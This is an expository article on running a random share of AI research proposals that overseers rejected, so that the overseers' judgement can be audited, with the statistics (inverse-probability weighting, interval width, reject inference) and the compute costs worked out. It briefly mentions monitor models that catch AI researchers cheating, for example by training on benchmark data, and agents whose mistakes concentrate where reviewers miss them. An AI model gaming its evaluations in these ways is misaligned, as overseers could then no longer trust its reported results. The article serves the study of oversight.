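# Randomized approval of AI-proposed research directions and its safety and compute costs

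## What random approval of rejected proposals is, and the problem it answers

Random approval is a way to check how well people choose among an AI system's research ideas. The system proposes a research direction or experiment and estimates the computing time it will use. A human overseer or panel approves or rejects each proposal. The laboratory then also runs a small, randomly chosen share of the rejected proposals. Lenders and payment companies have used the same method, approving some applicants and transactions they would normally turn down.

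Overseers have to reject many proposals because generating ideas takes far fewer resources than testing them. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a project that tried about ten AI-generated ideas to get one that worked. Its developers add that many academic laboratories lack the resources to test ideas in large numbers.

When overseers approve a proposal, the laboratory runs it and records an outcome label, such as success or failure. A rejected proposal gets no label, so the records don't show whether it would have failed or turned out to be excellent.

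### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this situation "selective labels", meaning that outcomes exist only for the cases a decision-maker approved. In its bail example, a court learns whether a defendant comes back for the hearing only if the judge released that defendant. The court can't assume that the jailed defendants would have behaved like the released ones, because the judge chose whom to release partly for reasons that aren't in the file, such as a defendant's manner in court.

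*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses this consequence compactly. X is the recorded information about a case, Y is the outcome, with Y = 1 for success, and D = 1 is a decision that lets the outcome be observed. Learning from observed outcomes estimates P(Y | X, D = 1). For research proposals, that is the chance of success for a proposal with these features *that the overseers also approved*. The laboratory wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance for any proposal with these features. The two are equal only if the overseers' verdict adds no information about success beyond X, which is usually false when the overseers are competent.

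A laboratory can find out from its own files whether it should have refused more proposals, but not whether it should have approved more, because rejected proposals are not carried out. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the same problem as a student consultant to a company that made very small loans. When the software would have refused a loan that the human loan officers had made, the repayment data showed whether the software was right. When it would have made a loan that the officers had refused, there was no repayment data to check.

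### What the approved proposals leave open

The running example is a hypothetical laboratory whose AI system submits 1,000 proposals. The overseers approve 300, of which 150 succeed, and reject the other 700. The system's track record, meaning the share of its approved proposals that succeeded, is therefore 50%. The laboratory uses this track record to decide how much autonomy the system gets.

The 150 successes among the approved proposals don't show how often the overseers were wrong to refuse one, because the records don't show how many of the 700 refused proposals would have worked. If none would have, every refusal was right. If 350 would have, the refused proposals were as likely to work as the approved ones, and the overseers did no better than choosing at random.

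The laboratory also can't tell whether the AI system has earned more autonomy. More autonomy means running proposals that the overseers would have stopped, so the laboratory needs to know the success rate across all 1,000 proposals. That rate could be as low as 15%, if every refused proposal would have failed, or as high as 85%, if every one would have succeeded. The 50% success rate among approved proposals depends on both the AI system and the people filtering its work. If the overseers have some skill, approving only their favourite 100 would raise that rate without any improvement in the AI system.

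Overseers' judgements of proposals may be unreliable. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Before any discussion, the researchers' preferences between proposals agreed an estimated 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they had discussed their differences and the study kept only the judgements they felt strongly about. It reached 77% on a final set of 92 pairs, limited to proposals with clearly different scores. A different panel would plausibly have approved a different 300 proposals. But the study measured only agreement between people and had no experimental outcomes to compare it with, so even the higher agreement doesn't show that the researchers were right.

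### Repairs that run nothing

The easiest way to fill in the missing outcomes of refused proposals is to count every refusal as a failure. Researchers have tried this in medicine. Many patients stay in a coma after a cardiac arrest, and when doctors withdraw life support the patient dies, so nobody learns whether that patient would have woken. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients, 1,429 of whom had no usable outcome for reasons like this. They point out that labelling such patients as bad outcomes produces models that mostly learn when physicians stopped treatment in the past. A laboratory that scored refusals as failures would likewise teach its AI system to write the kind of proposals its overseers already like.

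Shen and colleagues used informed guesses instead. Three to five clinicians reviewed each unclear case and estimated the patient's chance of recovery had treatment continued. The study treats these estimates as expert belief, not outcomes. Anthropic has done something similar with an AI system as the expert. For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic staff picked 129 moments at which a human researcher had taken a detour, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the human or the model had the better next step. The best model won 64% of these comparisons in April 2026. The judge could read about what followed from the human's step, but the model's step, as Anthropic describes the test, was only a suggestion. That may be good enough for comparing one model with the next, which is what Anthropic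 wanted, but it is a poor way to audit overseers because it checks their judgement against another judgement rather than an outcome.

A cleverer approach uses differences between decision-makers. Some judges release defendants whom others would jail, so the court has outcomes for some of the defendants a strict judge would jail. Lakkaraju and colleagues built a method on this, called contraction. A laboratory with several panels of unequal strictness could copy it, provided that proposals were assigned to panels more or less at random. A laboratory with one panel has no outcomes from a more lenient panel to use, and even several panels provide no outcomes for proposals that all of them reject.

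Another design, from work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that D'Amour reviews, randomizes whether a human decision-maker gets advice from an AI system, instead of randomizing approval. The human still makes every decision. This design can measure whether the advice improves the human's decisions, but it gives only bounds on how well an AI system would decide alone, meaning the lowest and highest values that the data allow. The width of the bounds comes from what D'Amour calls an ambiguous set, the cases that the human refused and the AI system would have accepted. In the running example, the AI system endorsed all 1,000 proposals, so all 700 refusals are in that set.

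None of this has settled the matter even for bail. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) still compares five ways to handle the missing outcomes in Pennsylvania court data. Courts and hospitals have to rely on such methods because they can hardly jail people or allocate ventilators at random, but a laboratory can decide at random whether to run most experiments.

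### The scheme, step by step

1. The AI system submits its proposals, and the overseers mark each one "approve" or "refuse" and write the verdict down.
2. The overseers go through the refusals and set aside those they judge hazardous. These form the excluded class, and no draw ever touches them. The remaining refusals are the eligible rejects.
3. The laboratory fixes an approval probability for each eligible reject, the known chance that it will run, and records it before the draw.
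4. A random number generator makes the draw.
5. Staff or agents run the selected proposals as they run the approved ones, with the compute that each proposal asked for.
6. Graders give every finished proposal an outcome label by the same criteria.

In the example, the overseers judge 100 of the 700 rejected proposals hazardous, which leaves 600 eligible for random approval. Each has a one-in-ten chance of approval. The draw selects 60, and 12 of those succeed.

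| Group | Proposals | Run | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 300 | 300 | 150 |
| Eligible rejects | 600 | 60 | 12 |
| Excluded class | 100 | 0 | unknown |

The refused proposals that ran succeeded one time in five, compared with one in two for the approved ones. The overseers have some skill, but they are also turning away work that would have succeeded. The laboratory could not have known either of these things before the draw.

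The draw has to be random. If the overseers instead picked the 60 rejects they found most promising, the outcomes would describe only promising rejects. Recording the probability lets an analyst work out how many unseen proposals each observed one represents, which is the basis of inverse-probability weighting. The overseers also have to give their verdicts before the draw, because they have less reason to think hard about a proposal if they know it will run regardless.

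Step 5 relies on an assumption that is easy to violate. The statistical methods that D'Amour reviews require that an outcome depend only on the decision, not on how someone reached it. A research team can violate this without meaning to. If the team thinks a refused proposal is a waste of time, it may spend an afternoon debugging it when it would have spent a week on an approved one, and the resulting failure will seem to justify the refusal. The obvious precaution is to hide a proposal's origin from the people who run and grade it. These methods also assume that one case does not affect another, but research proposals often do affect each other, since a surprising result changes what everyone tries next.

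The labels can also be wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that in alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, optimisation pressure concentrates agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Random approval widens the set of proposals that get a label but doesn't make the labels more accurate. How serious this is depends on the kind of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith separates work where the test is whether a number went up, work that people can check as in ordinary science, and conceptual work that they can assess mainly by thinking about it. Random approval is most useful for proposals whose results someone can measure. Running a conceptual proposal produces an essay, which the overseers must again judge by their own opinion.

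Bail also has an excluded class. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, defendants arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before trial. If no judge may release them, court data can't show how they would have behaved. Likewise, if none of the 100 hazardous proposals may be approved, no data can show how they would have turned out.

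### Laboratories in 2026

Until recently the question had little practical importance, because people chose nearly all the experiments. For Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude, which Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers (AARs), proposed their own ideas on a set alignment problem, ran the experiments and analysed the results. Anthropic suggests that AARs might succeed in directions that human researchers would have given up on. Randomly approving some rejected proposals would test this. According to Anthropic's account of where its research is heading, running an experiment now takes almost no human time, and the question shifts towards "Which of these experiments is worth running?" The change extends beyond software. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes a robot scientist that picks questions about baker's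 yeast, proposes experiments and evaluates the results.

AI agents now do much of the rejecting too. In *FARS* (2026), an automated system for machine-learning research, one agent prunes weak directions early and another accepts proposals, sends them back for revision or rejects them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, each AAR ranks a few candidate methods and writes up only its top choice. A monitoring model then reads the code, and the evaluator scores only what the monitor approves. The monitor looks for cheating, such as training on benchmark data, so its rejections don't need a second look, because a cheating method's score wouldn't be useful. But overseers never see the candidates that an AAR ranked second and third, so a random draw from the proposals that reach overseers would never include them.

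As of early December 2026, no laboratory was publicly known to have used random approval on AI proposals, though a company could easily do so without publishing it.

Rejected ideas sometimes return without random approval. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent oversaw a physics laboratory as principal investigator. In about 30 hours it rejected 75 proposals from other agents, accepting nothing in the first 17 batches. It then named one of the rejected ideas as the best starting point and wrote a critique of it. New proposers reworked the idea, the principal investigator accepted the revision, and it developed into the study's main result, a rule for the minimum number of calibration measurements needed to predict how a group of quantum spins will respond to microwave pulses. A later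 experiment supported the predictions.

That is one idea in 75. The agent that had refused it also chose it for rescue, and the proposers rewrote it before anyone tested it, so the case gives no estimate of how many of the other 74 were worth running. It does show two complications that a random draw would face. First, the principal investigator rejected some proposals for logical errors or for lacking a feasible test, but others because the result was already known or too slight to matter. An experiment that confirms a known result will nearly always succeed, so unless graders also judged whether the result was worth having, the draw would make sensible refusals look like mistakes. Second, refusals affected later proposals. A manager agent listed the families of ideas that kept failing, which accounted for 52 of the 56 fresh proposals up to then, and barred them from later rounds. The next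 nine proposals explored seven new directions, as intended. But if the principal investigator had been wrong about one of the barred families, the proposers would have stopped suggesting it, and a draw among later refusals could not have recovered it.

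## How random approval produces an unbiased estimate

In the running example, each of the 600 eligible rejected proposals had a one-in-ten chance of running. Each one that ran therefore counts as ten, so the 12 successes among them count as 120. The 300 approved proposals were certain to run, so each of their 150 successes counts once. The estimate is 270 successes among 900 proposals, or 30%, compared with 50% for the approved proposals alone.

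Inverse-probability weighting counts each observed outcome 1/p times, where p is the research direction's approval probability. The resulting total is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after the two statisticians who published it for survey work in 1952.

### The derivation

Give every proposal a number i. Let yᵢ be 1 if proposal i would succeed when run and 0 if it would fail. Nobody knows yᵢ in advance, but the argument treats it as a fixed fact about the proposal. Let pᵢ be the approval probability, and let Iᵢ be 1 if the proposal runs and 0 if it doesn't. The laboratory wants the total number of successes, T = Σ yᵢ, and estimates it with

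T* = Σ Iᵢ yᵢ / pᵢ

Proposals that didn't run have Iᵢ = 0 and drop out, so the laboratory can compute T* without knowing how they would have turned out. Now average T* over every way the draw could have gone. Only the Iᵢ change from one draw to the next, and the average of Iᵢ is pᵢ, so

E[T*] = Σ pᵢ yᵢ / pᵢ = Σ yᵢ = T

The proof in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (Dagdoug and Haziza, 2026) assumes only that every pᵢ is above zero. A proposal with pᵢ = 0 can never run, so it can't contribute to T*. The 30% estimate therefore covers 900 proposals and leaves out the 100 in the excluded class.

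If a rejected proposal would succeed and has a one-in-ten chance of running, it adds ten to the total when it runs and nothing when it doesn't, so it adds one on average. The estimate from any one draw can still be well off, since "unbiased" means only that the errors average out over repeated draws.

The proof requires no assumptions about the overseers. The estimate is unbiased whether their judgment is excellent, prejudiced or arbitrary, because a random number generator chooses which of the proposals they refuse are run anyway.

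The weights matter most when the chances differ. Suppose the laboratory had given 200 of the rejects a 20% chance of being run and the other 400 a 5% chance, and had run 40 from the first group and 20 from the second. If 10 of the 40 and 2 of the 20 succeeded, the raw rate would again be 12 in 60, or 20%. The weighted total is 10 × 5 + 2 × 20 = 90, which is 15% of 600. The raw rate is too high because the first group, which succeeded more often, supplied two thirds of the runs but only one third of the rejects.

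*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) tested the method in a simulated hospital. Models predicted laboratory results, and the software warned doctors against ordering tests whose results were nearly certain. When doctors follow a warning, the test isn't run, so the models are scored only on the hard cases. This underestimated a model's performance by up to 20%, perhaps enough for a hospital to scrap a tool that worked. Corbin and colleagues had the software withhold a random share of its warnings and weighted the resulting tests by the inverse of that share. This recovered the true performance at every share they tried, from 99% down to 1%. They considered basing the weights on an estimate of how often doctors ignore warnings, but doctors' reasons for ignoring a warning may not be in the patient's record. Manapat's *Counterfactual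 evaluation of machine learning models* describes the same remedy for card payments that Stripe would otherwise block.

### How precise the estimate is

Sixty runs is a small sample, so a 20% success rate has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 60), or about 5 percentage points. The textbook 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 10% to 30%. Wilson's interval, which is more accurate with small counts, runs from 12% to 32%. If a laboratory repeated the exercise many times and computed such an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

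Between about 71 and 191 of the 600 eligible rejects (about 12% to 32%) would have worked, which puts the success rate over all 900 proposals between about 25% and 38%. Before the draw, that rate could have been anywhere from 17% to 83%. All 300 approved proposals ran, so their 50% success rate has no sampling error. It is well above the range for the rejects, so the gap between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance in the small sample.

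Small approval probabilities widen the interval quickly. If the laboratory draws separately for each proposal, one that would succeed adds (1 − p)/p to the variance of the estimated total, where p is its chance of approval. That is 9 at a 10% chance and 99 at a 1% chance. With 120 true successes among the rejects, the standard error of the total is about 33 at 10% and 109 at 1%, which makes the second estimate nearly useless. Even a single proposal with a 1% chance adds 100 successes to the estimated total if it is drawn and succeeds. Unequal weights also waste runs. In the example with 20% and 5% chances, the 60 runs give roughly as much information as 40 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each run's weight. The choice of probabilities depends partly on compute, but a laboratory should not expect to learn much from a very low one.

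**Rare but very valuable successes** make estimation harder, and research probably has more of them than lending does. Suppose that 117 of the rejects would be ordinary successes worth one unit each, and three would be breakthroughs worth 100 each, for a total value of 417. About 73% of draws of 60 would include no breakthrough, giving an estimate near 117. About 24% would include exactly one, giving an estimate near 1,117. The average over all draws is still 417, but hardly any single draw gives an estimate close to that. The usual interval fails too, because a sample with no breakthrough contains no evidence that breakthroughs exist.

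A laboratory can address this by reporting the success rate separately from the value of the successes, and by pooling draws over several years before drawing conclusions about value. A better formula would not fix the problem. The laboratory should also be careful not to treat zero breakthroughs in 60 runs as evidence that the rate is zero, because that result is compatible with a rate of up to about 5%, or as many as 30 breakthroughs among the 600 rejects.

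**Near-duplicate proposals** shrink the sample without changing its apparent size. AI systems can easily produce five variants of one idea, and if the idea is bad all five will probably fail. Suppose the laboratory draws whole families of m variants and runs them together, perhaps because they share a training run. Let r be the correlation between outcomes within a family, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always succeed or fail together. The sum of m outcomes has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each r times as large as a variance, so the variance of the average grows by the design effect:

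1 + (m − 1)r

With families of five and a correlation (r) of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 60 runs provide as much information as 20 independent runs. The table keeps r at 0.5 and the observed success rate at 20%.

| Variants per family | Design effect | Effective runs out of 60 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 12% to 32% |
| 3 | 2 | 30 | 10% to 37% |
| 5 | 3 | 20 | 8% to 42% |
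| 10 | 5.5 | 11 | 6% to 50% |

In the last row, the laboratory can barely distinguish the results of its rejects from those of its approved proposals. It can avoid this by drawing single proposals instead of families. If the 600 rejects consist of 120 families of five, a draw of 60 single proposals reaches about 49 families, and the interval for those 600 rejects is the usual one for a simple random sample of 60. The laboratory still loses some precision if it wants to predict how the AI system's *next* 600 rejects would do, because the 60 proposals represent only about 49 separate ideas.

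**Forecasts** can narrow the interval. Suppose that before the draw someone writes down a predicted chance of success, mᵢ, for every reject. The laboratory adds up the predictions and then uses the random runs to correct them:

T* = Σ mᵢ + Σ Iᵢ (yᵢ − mᵢ) / pᵢ

Suppose the forecasts sum to 90 successes over all 600 rejects and to 10.5 over the 60 that ran. The average for a draw of 60 is 9, so the proposals in this draw were slightly more promising than usual. They produced 12 successes, 1.5 more than forecast. Because one in ten rejects ran, that excess is multiplied by ten, and the corrected estimate is 90 + 15 = 105 successes instead of the uncorrected 12 × 10 = 120.

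Dagdoug and Haziza show that this version stays unbiased however bad the forecasts are, and that its variance depends on the forecast errors instead of the raw outcomes. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) traces the same estimator to survey sampling in the 1970s. The forecasts must be independent of the draw. If a forecasting model is trained on the random runs, the laboratory should train it on one part of the runs and apply it to the other. With that precaution, the forecasts can come from anyone, including the AI system that wrote the proposals, because the estimate is unbiased even if they are wrong.

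### Corrections that use no draw

Without the random runs, the laboratory would have nothing to check its forecasts against. Lenders have had this problem for decades, and they call estimating refused applicants' outcomes "reject inference". Statisticians have developed several methods for it, all of which require some assumption about what the decision-makers saw but did not record.

Reweighting looks most like the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. An analyst uses the files to estimate each approved proposal's probability of approval, given its recorded features, and weights its outcome by the inverse of that probability. This works only if the files record everything relevant that the overseers acted on. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) explicitly assumes this condition. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic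 Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) also requires overlap, which here means that overseers approve at least some proposals of every recorded type.

Overlap can fail badly in practice. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) re-examined 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 63.4% of existing customers who applied but 6.5% of new ones. The bank had outcomes for 4,000 borrowers. After reweighting, one borrower could count for up to 307 applicants, and the 4,000 outcomes gave about as much precision as 342 equally weighted ones.

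Hidden information causes more bias. Suppose one in ten proposals that look dull on paper has a hidden merit that makes it succeed, while the others fail. The overseers know about some of these merits, and they approve 80% of the proposals that have one and 10% of those that don't. Of the approved proposals, 47% succeed, but only 2.4% of the refused ones would. Reweighting on recorded features would apply the 47% to both groups, because their recorded features are identical.

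Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, examine this mechanism in heart disease. Doctors send a patient with a normal-looking electrocardiogram for invasive testing only when something else worries them, so among tested patients a normal result can look like a warning sign. Three models trained on tested patients ranked those patients well, scoring 0.74 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Among untested patients they scored 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing. The size of the drop is uncertain because the scores are for different outcomes: a procedure to reopen or bypass an artery for tested patients, and a serious cardiac event within 30 days for untested patients. Even so, an AI system trained only on approved research could make the same mistake and learn that dull-looking proposals tend to succeed.

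The Heckman selection model allows for hidden information but has to assume what form it takes. It has one equation for approval and one for the outcome, each with an error term for information missing from the file. If the two errors are correlated, approved proposals did better or worse than their recorded features predict, and the model estimates that difference and removes it. *Heckman selection-t model* (2020) points out that no correction is needed if the errors are uncorrelated. The standard version assumes that the errors follow a joint normal distribution. According to *Copula based generalized additive models with non-random sample selection* (2015), it also needs a variable that affects approval and has no direct effect on the outcome, and critics have long objected that its results are fragile when the assumptions fail. The number of items on the meeting's agenda might serve as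 that variable. A random draw would fully meet the requirement, but a laboratory that approves proposals by random draw has little need for the model.

Bücker studies the opposite kind of variable, a "shadow variable" that predicts the outcome but plays no part in the decision once the outcome and the other features are known. He proves that when a decision-maker scores cases to predict the same outcome, a recorded characteristic that improves the score can't be a shadow variable, because the decision-maker will have used it. An earlier analysis of the German bank had relied on the number of months at the current address, which barely predicted repayment. The data were consistent with a good borrower's odds of acceptance being 1.6 times a bad borrower's, or 630,000 times. A laboratory with competent overseers would have much the same problem, because they would already have used any recorded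 characteristic that helped predict a proposal's outcome.

Imputation fills in the missing outcomes. A common version in lending assumes that refused applicants are riskier than accepted ones with the same score, by an amount an expert supplies. If the lending decision depended on hidden information, the result depends entirely on the expert's number and no data can test it, which is why *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) advises care.

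Random approval has allowed researchers to compare these methods. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used 1,967 loans that the lender Monedo had approved at random in Spain. Of those borrowers, 66% defaulted, compared with 39% of the ones Monedo had accepted in the normal way. The researchers tested how well each method could predict a scoring model's performance on the random loans without using those loans. Ignoring the refused applicants gave a typical error of 0.123 on the same ranking scale, and reweighting gave 0.128. The researchers' own method, which repeatedly filled in the refused applicants' outcomes at random using risk scores from an existing model, cut the error to 0.011. When they instead used the corrections to train new scoring models, a Heckman-style model ranked applicants barely better than one that ignored refusals.

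That is a very good result for imputation, and a laboratory that approves no proposals at random should probably try something like it. But Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so its files probably held nearly everything that went into its decisions. A panel of researchers arguing about proposals leaves much more out of its records. Monedo also needed the random loans to find out which correction to trust.

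*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends stating a limit on how far refused cases can differ from approved ones, then reporting the resulting bounds instead of a guess. If the laboratory assumes only that its refused proposals were no more likely to succeed than its approved ones, the success rate over the 900 proposals lies between 17% and 50%. This range is about two and a half times as wide as the interval from 60 random runs.

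### What the draw does not protect against

Randomization removes the need for assumptions about how the overseers chose. It doesn't correct mistakes people make after the draw, and the weights magnify those mistakes. If the chance of approval is one in ten, each randomly approved run has a weight of ten, so grading one wrongly moves the estimated total by ten.

Suppose that 16 of the 60 random runs succeeded, but the graders knew which runs the overseers had refused and marked four borderline successes as failures. The estimated success rate of the rejected ideas would drop from 27% to 20%, making the overseers look better than they are. To prevent this, the laboratory can put random and approved runs in one queue, remove the overseers' verdicts, and write the grading criteria before any results come in. This blinding makes the grading even-handed, though not necessarily correct. To test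 it, the laboratory can ask the graders afterwards to guess which runs were randomly selected. If they do clearly better than chance, the blinding failed. This will sometimes happen because refused ideas tend to look odd, and an automatic measurement is then safer than a grader's opinion.

Hiding the verdicts also helps keep the people or agents who run the experiments from neglecting refused proposals, or from trying extra hard with them to prove the panel wrong. The laboratory should also fix the terms of each run in advance:

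- the same rule for assigning staff or agents
- the compute that the proposal asked for, with no quiet cuts
- the same number of debugging attempts and the same rule for stopping

Researchers can check whether both groups got equal treatment by comparing logs of hours and retries. An AI agent that runs its own proposal may still have the refusal in its context or notes. Having a fresh copy run the proposal, with no other information, avoids this.

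Overseers may also refuse to follow the draw. This is a practical concern, since staff at one lender did not comply with a random-approval trial. Suppose overseers cancel the 15 of 60 selected proposals they like least, and 12 of the remaining 45 succeed. The laboratory might report a 27% success rate, but the approval probabilities behind that figure are no longer known because the overseers' preferences have affected the selection. It is safer to keep all 60 proposals in the calculation. The sample's success rate then lies between 20% (12 in 60), if every cancelled proposal would have failed, and 45% (27 in 60), if every one would have succeeded. That range does not include sampling error, and the cancellations add more uncertainty than the small sample does.

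Overseers can also bias the estimate before the draw by marking a proposal hazardous because they think it is silly. The laboratory should therefore lock both the exclusions and the verdicts before the draw, and have someone outside the panel conduct it. Overseers must still be able to stop a run that turns out to be dangerous, but they should have to give the reason in writing, and the proposal should stay in the count with its outcome marked as unknown.

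When runs share computers, random runs may slow down approved ones or each other. Whether a proposal succeeds then depends partly on which other proposals were drawn, so yᵢ is no longer a fixed number. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) covers this case. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator remains unbiased for an average of each proposal's result over the possible draws, but the usual variance formulas can fail, so the interval may be too narrow. A laboratory can avoid most of this problem by setting aside a fixed pool of compute for random runs, guaranteeing each run a share, and drawing a fixed number of proposals so that the load stays the same. The estimate of 120 successes then applies to rejected proposals run with adequate resources. The laboratory should expect fewer successes if it runs all 600 at once on the same machines.

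## How many rejected proposals to run, and what the compute costs

The one-in-ten chance in the running example is arbitrary. A higher chance would give a more precise estimate but use more compute on proposals that the overseers expect to fail. Decision theorists call this a trade-off between exploration (trying uncertain options to learn about them) and exploitation (choosing the options that now look best). The trade-off is difficult for research proposals because the laboratory learns nothing from refusing one.

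### When only approval teaches anything

Theorists call this problem "apple tasting". A person inspects apples one at a time, some of them rotten, and either tastes each one or throws it away. Tasting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one are both mistakes. Only tasting reveals whether an apple was good, so someone who throws away every green apple will never learn that green apples are fine.

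Helmbold, Littlestone and Long found a way to limit the mistakes in 2000, and Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate their result. Start with a sorting rule that corrects itself whenever it turns out to be wrong. Suppose that, if it saw every outcome, the rule would taste at most M₊ rotten apples and discard at most M₋ good ones before it had nothing left to learn. Now add a draw: whenever the rule would discard an apple, taste it anyway with probability p. Over T apples, the draw wastes at most pT tastes on rotten ones. Each of the M₋ errors stays hidden until the draw happens to expose it, which takes about 1/p good apples on average. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

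M₊ + pT + M₋/p

This is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), which gives the published bound, M₊ + 2√(T·M₋).

Suppose a laboratory expects 1,000 proposals and a rule with M₋ = 10. The best p is 10%, and the bound is 200 mistakes on top of M₊. With 100,000 proposals, the best p falls to 1% and the bound rises to 2,000, so a hundred times as many proposals raise this part of the bound only tenfold. The share of rejected proposals that the laboratory should run shrinks over time, although the number of random runs grows.

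The amount of exploration also depends on what the laboratory is looking for. If exactly one kind of apple is rotten, someone who tastes everything makes only one mistake. If exactly one kind is good, among infinitely many, Raman and colleagues show that the number of mistakes grows with √T, even though a person who saw every outcome would make only one. Research seems closer to the second case.

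These results assume that some rule in the set sorts the apples perfectly, which no rule will do for research proposals. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long left the noisy case open, and Raman and colleagues settled it. They show that regret, here the number of extra mistakes compared with the best fixed rule, still grows roughly with √T. The bounds are too far apart to set a budget. For 1,000 proposals and a set of rules of modest complexity (a Littlestone dimension of 10, meaning that a learner who sees every outcome might need ten mistakes to find the right rule), they place regret between 35 and 788.

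A laboratory with a backlog can also choose which proposal to decide on next. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies this setting, where the learner picks each case from a finite pool. Rejecting a proposal still produces no feedback, so choosing the order doesn't remove the need to explore.

The simplest policy is to run a fixed random share of rejected proposals indefinitely. The compute this uses grows in proportion to the number of proposals, so in the long run it wastes more than a shrinking share would. But the theory behind a shrinking share assumes there is one best rule to find. When a laboratory replaces its AI system with a new model or changes its overseers, some of what it learned no longer applies. A fixed share is then a reasonable default, and it is much easier to audit.

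**A policy that becomes stricter** is better if the laboratory only wants successes. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, considers cases that all look alike and share an unknown chance of success. An approval earns 1 − c if it succeeds and loses c if it fails, while a refusal earns nothing. If the laboratory knew the chance of success, it would approve whenever that chance exceeded c. Since it doesn't, it also benefits from an approval by learning the outcome, which improves later decisions.

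Suppose c is 0.6, each decision counts for 90% as much as the one before, and the laboratory starts with no idea of the success rate, so its best guess is 50%. The first approval loses 0.1 on average. If it succeeds, the best guess rises to two thirds, and approving every later proposal of that type is worth (0.667 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.9), or about 0.67. The first proposal succeeds half the time and the later approvals start one step later, so they add 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.67, or about 0.3. The first approval is therefore worth at least 0.2 overall, and the laboratory should run the proposal even though it expects that run to lose money.

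If that first run fails, the best guess drops to one third, and another test costs more than the laboratory could hope to gain from it, so the best policy is to stop. Wei proves that the threshold for approval rises towards c as outcomes accumulate, so approval becomes harder over time. Once the policy stops approving, no new outcomes arrive, so it never starts again. In this example, there is a 16% chance that the laboratory has permanently given up on a type of proposal worth approving. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the method to cases with recorded features by running a separate policy of this kind for each combination of features.

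The permanent stop depends on valuing the near future more than the distant future. When Wei instead maximises the average reward over an unlimited number of cases, the best policies keep the approval probability above zero whatever the outcomes so far. Any finite amount of testing leaves that average unchanged, while a wrong refusal that lasts forever lowers it substantially. A laboratory that expects to assess AI proposals for many years therefore has a reason to keep approving some at random, even if it cares only about successes.

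*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) tested exploration on job applications to a large American company, which learns whether an applicant is worth hiring only if it grants an interview. The paper compared the company's recruiters with two algorithms. One picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other picked those with the highest optimistic estimate of that chance, so among applicants with equal predictions it favored those whose predictions were least certain.

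| Who chose the interviewees | Estimated share hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Best prediction | 32% | 4.2% |
| Optimistic prediction | 27% | 24.3% |

The exploring algorithm's hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the purely predictive algorithm's, but still far higher than the recruiters', and it selected people whom both of the others passed over. The hiring rates are estimates, since most of these applicants were never interviewed. Li and colleagues reweighted the outcomes of similar applicants who were interviewed. This method could mislead if recruiters picked better applicants by using information outside the file, but there was some evidence that they didn't. The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and those picked by strict screeners did no better than those picked by lenient ones. The same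 may not hold for a laboratory's overseers.

### A good track record costs some successes

The optimistic algorithm and Wei's threshold policy both choose cases based on earlier results, and neither needs a random draw. Choosing this way is efficient, but it biases simple averages. For example, a laboratory might run one proposal of a type that succeeds half the time, and run a second only if the first succeeds. The observed success rate for that type would be 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and 100% a quarter of the time, which averages 37.5%. Pooling the runs of many types can instead overstate the average success rate, because types that do well get more runs. If half the types succeed 80% of the time and half 20%, this stopping rule gives a pooled success rate of 56%, although the average type succeeds 50% of the time.

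To get an unbiased track record, the laboratory needs to weight the outcomes, which requires a recorded approval probability above zero for every eligible rejected proposal. Adaptive policies push many of those probabilities to zero. A compromise policy has to keep them above zero and give up some successes as a result.

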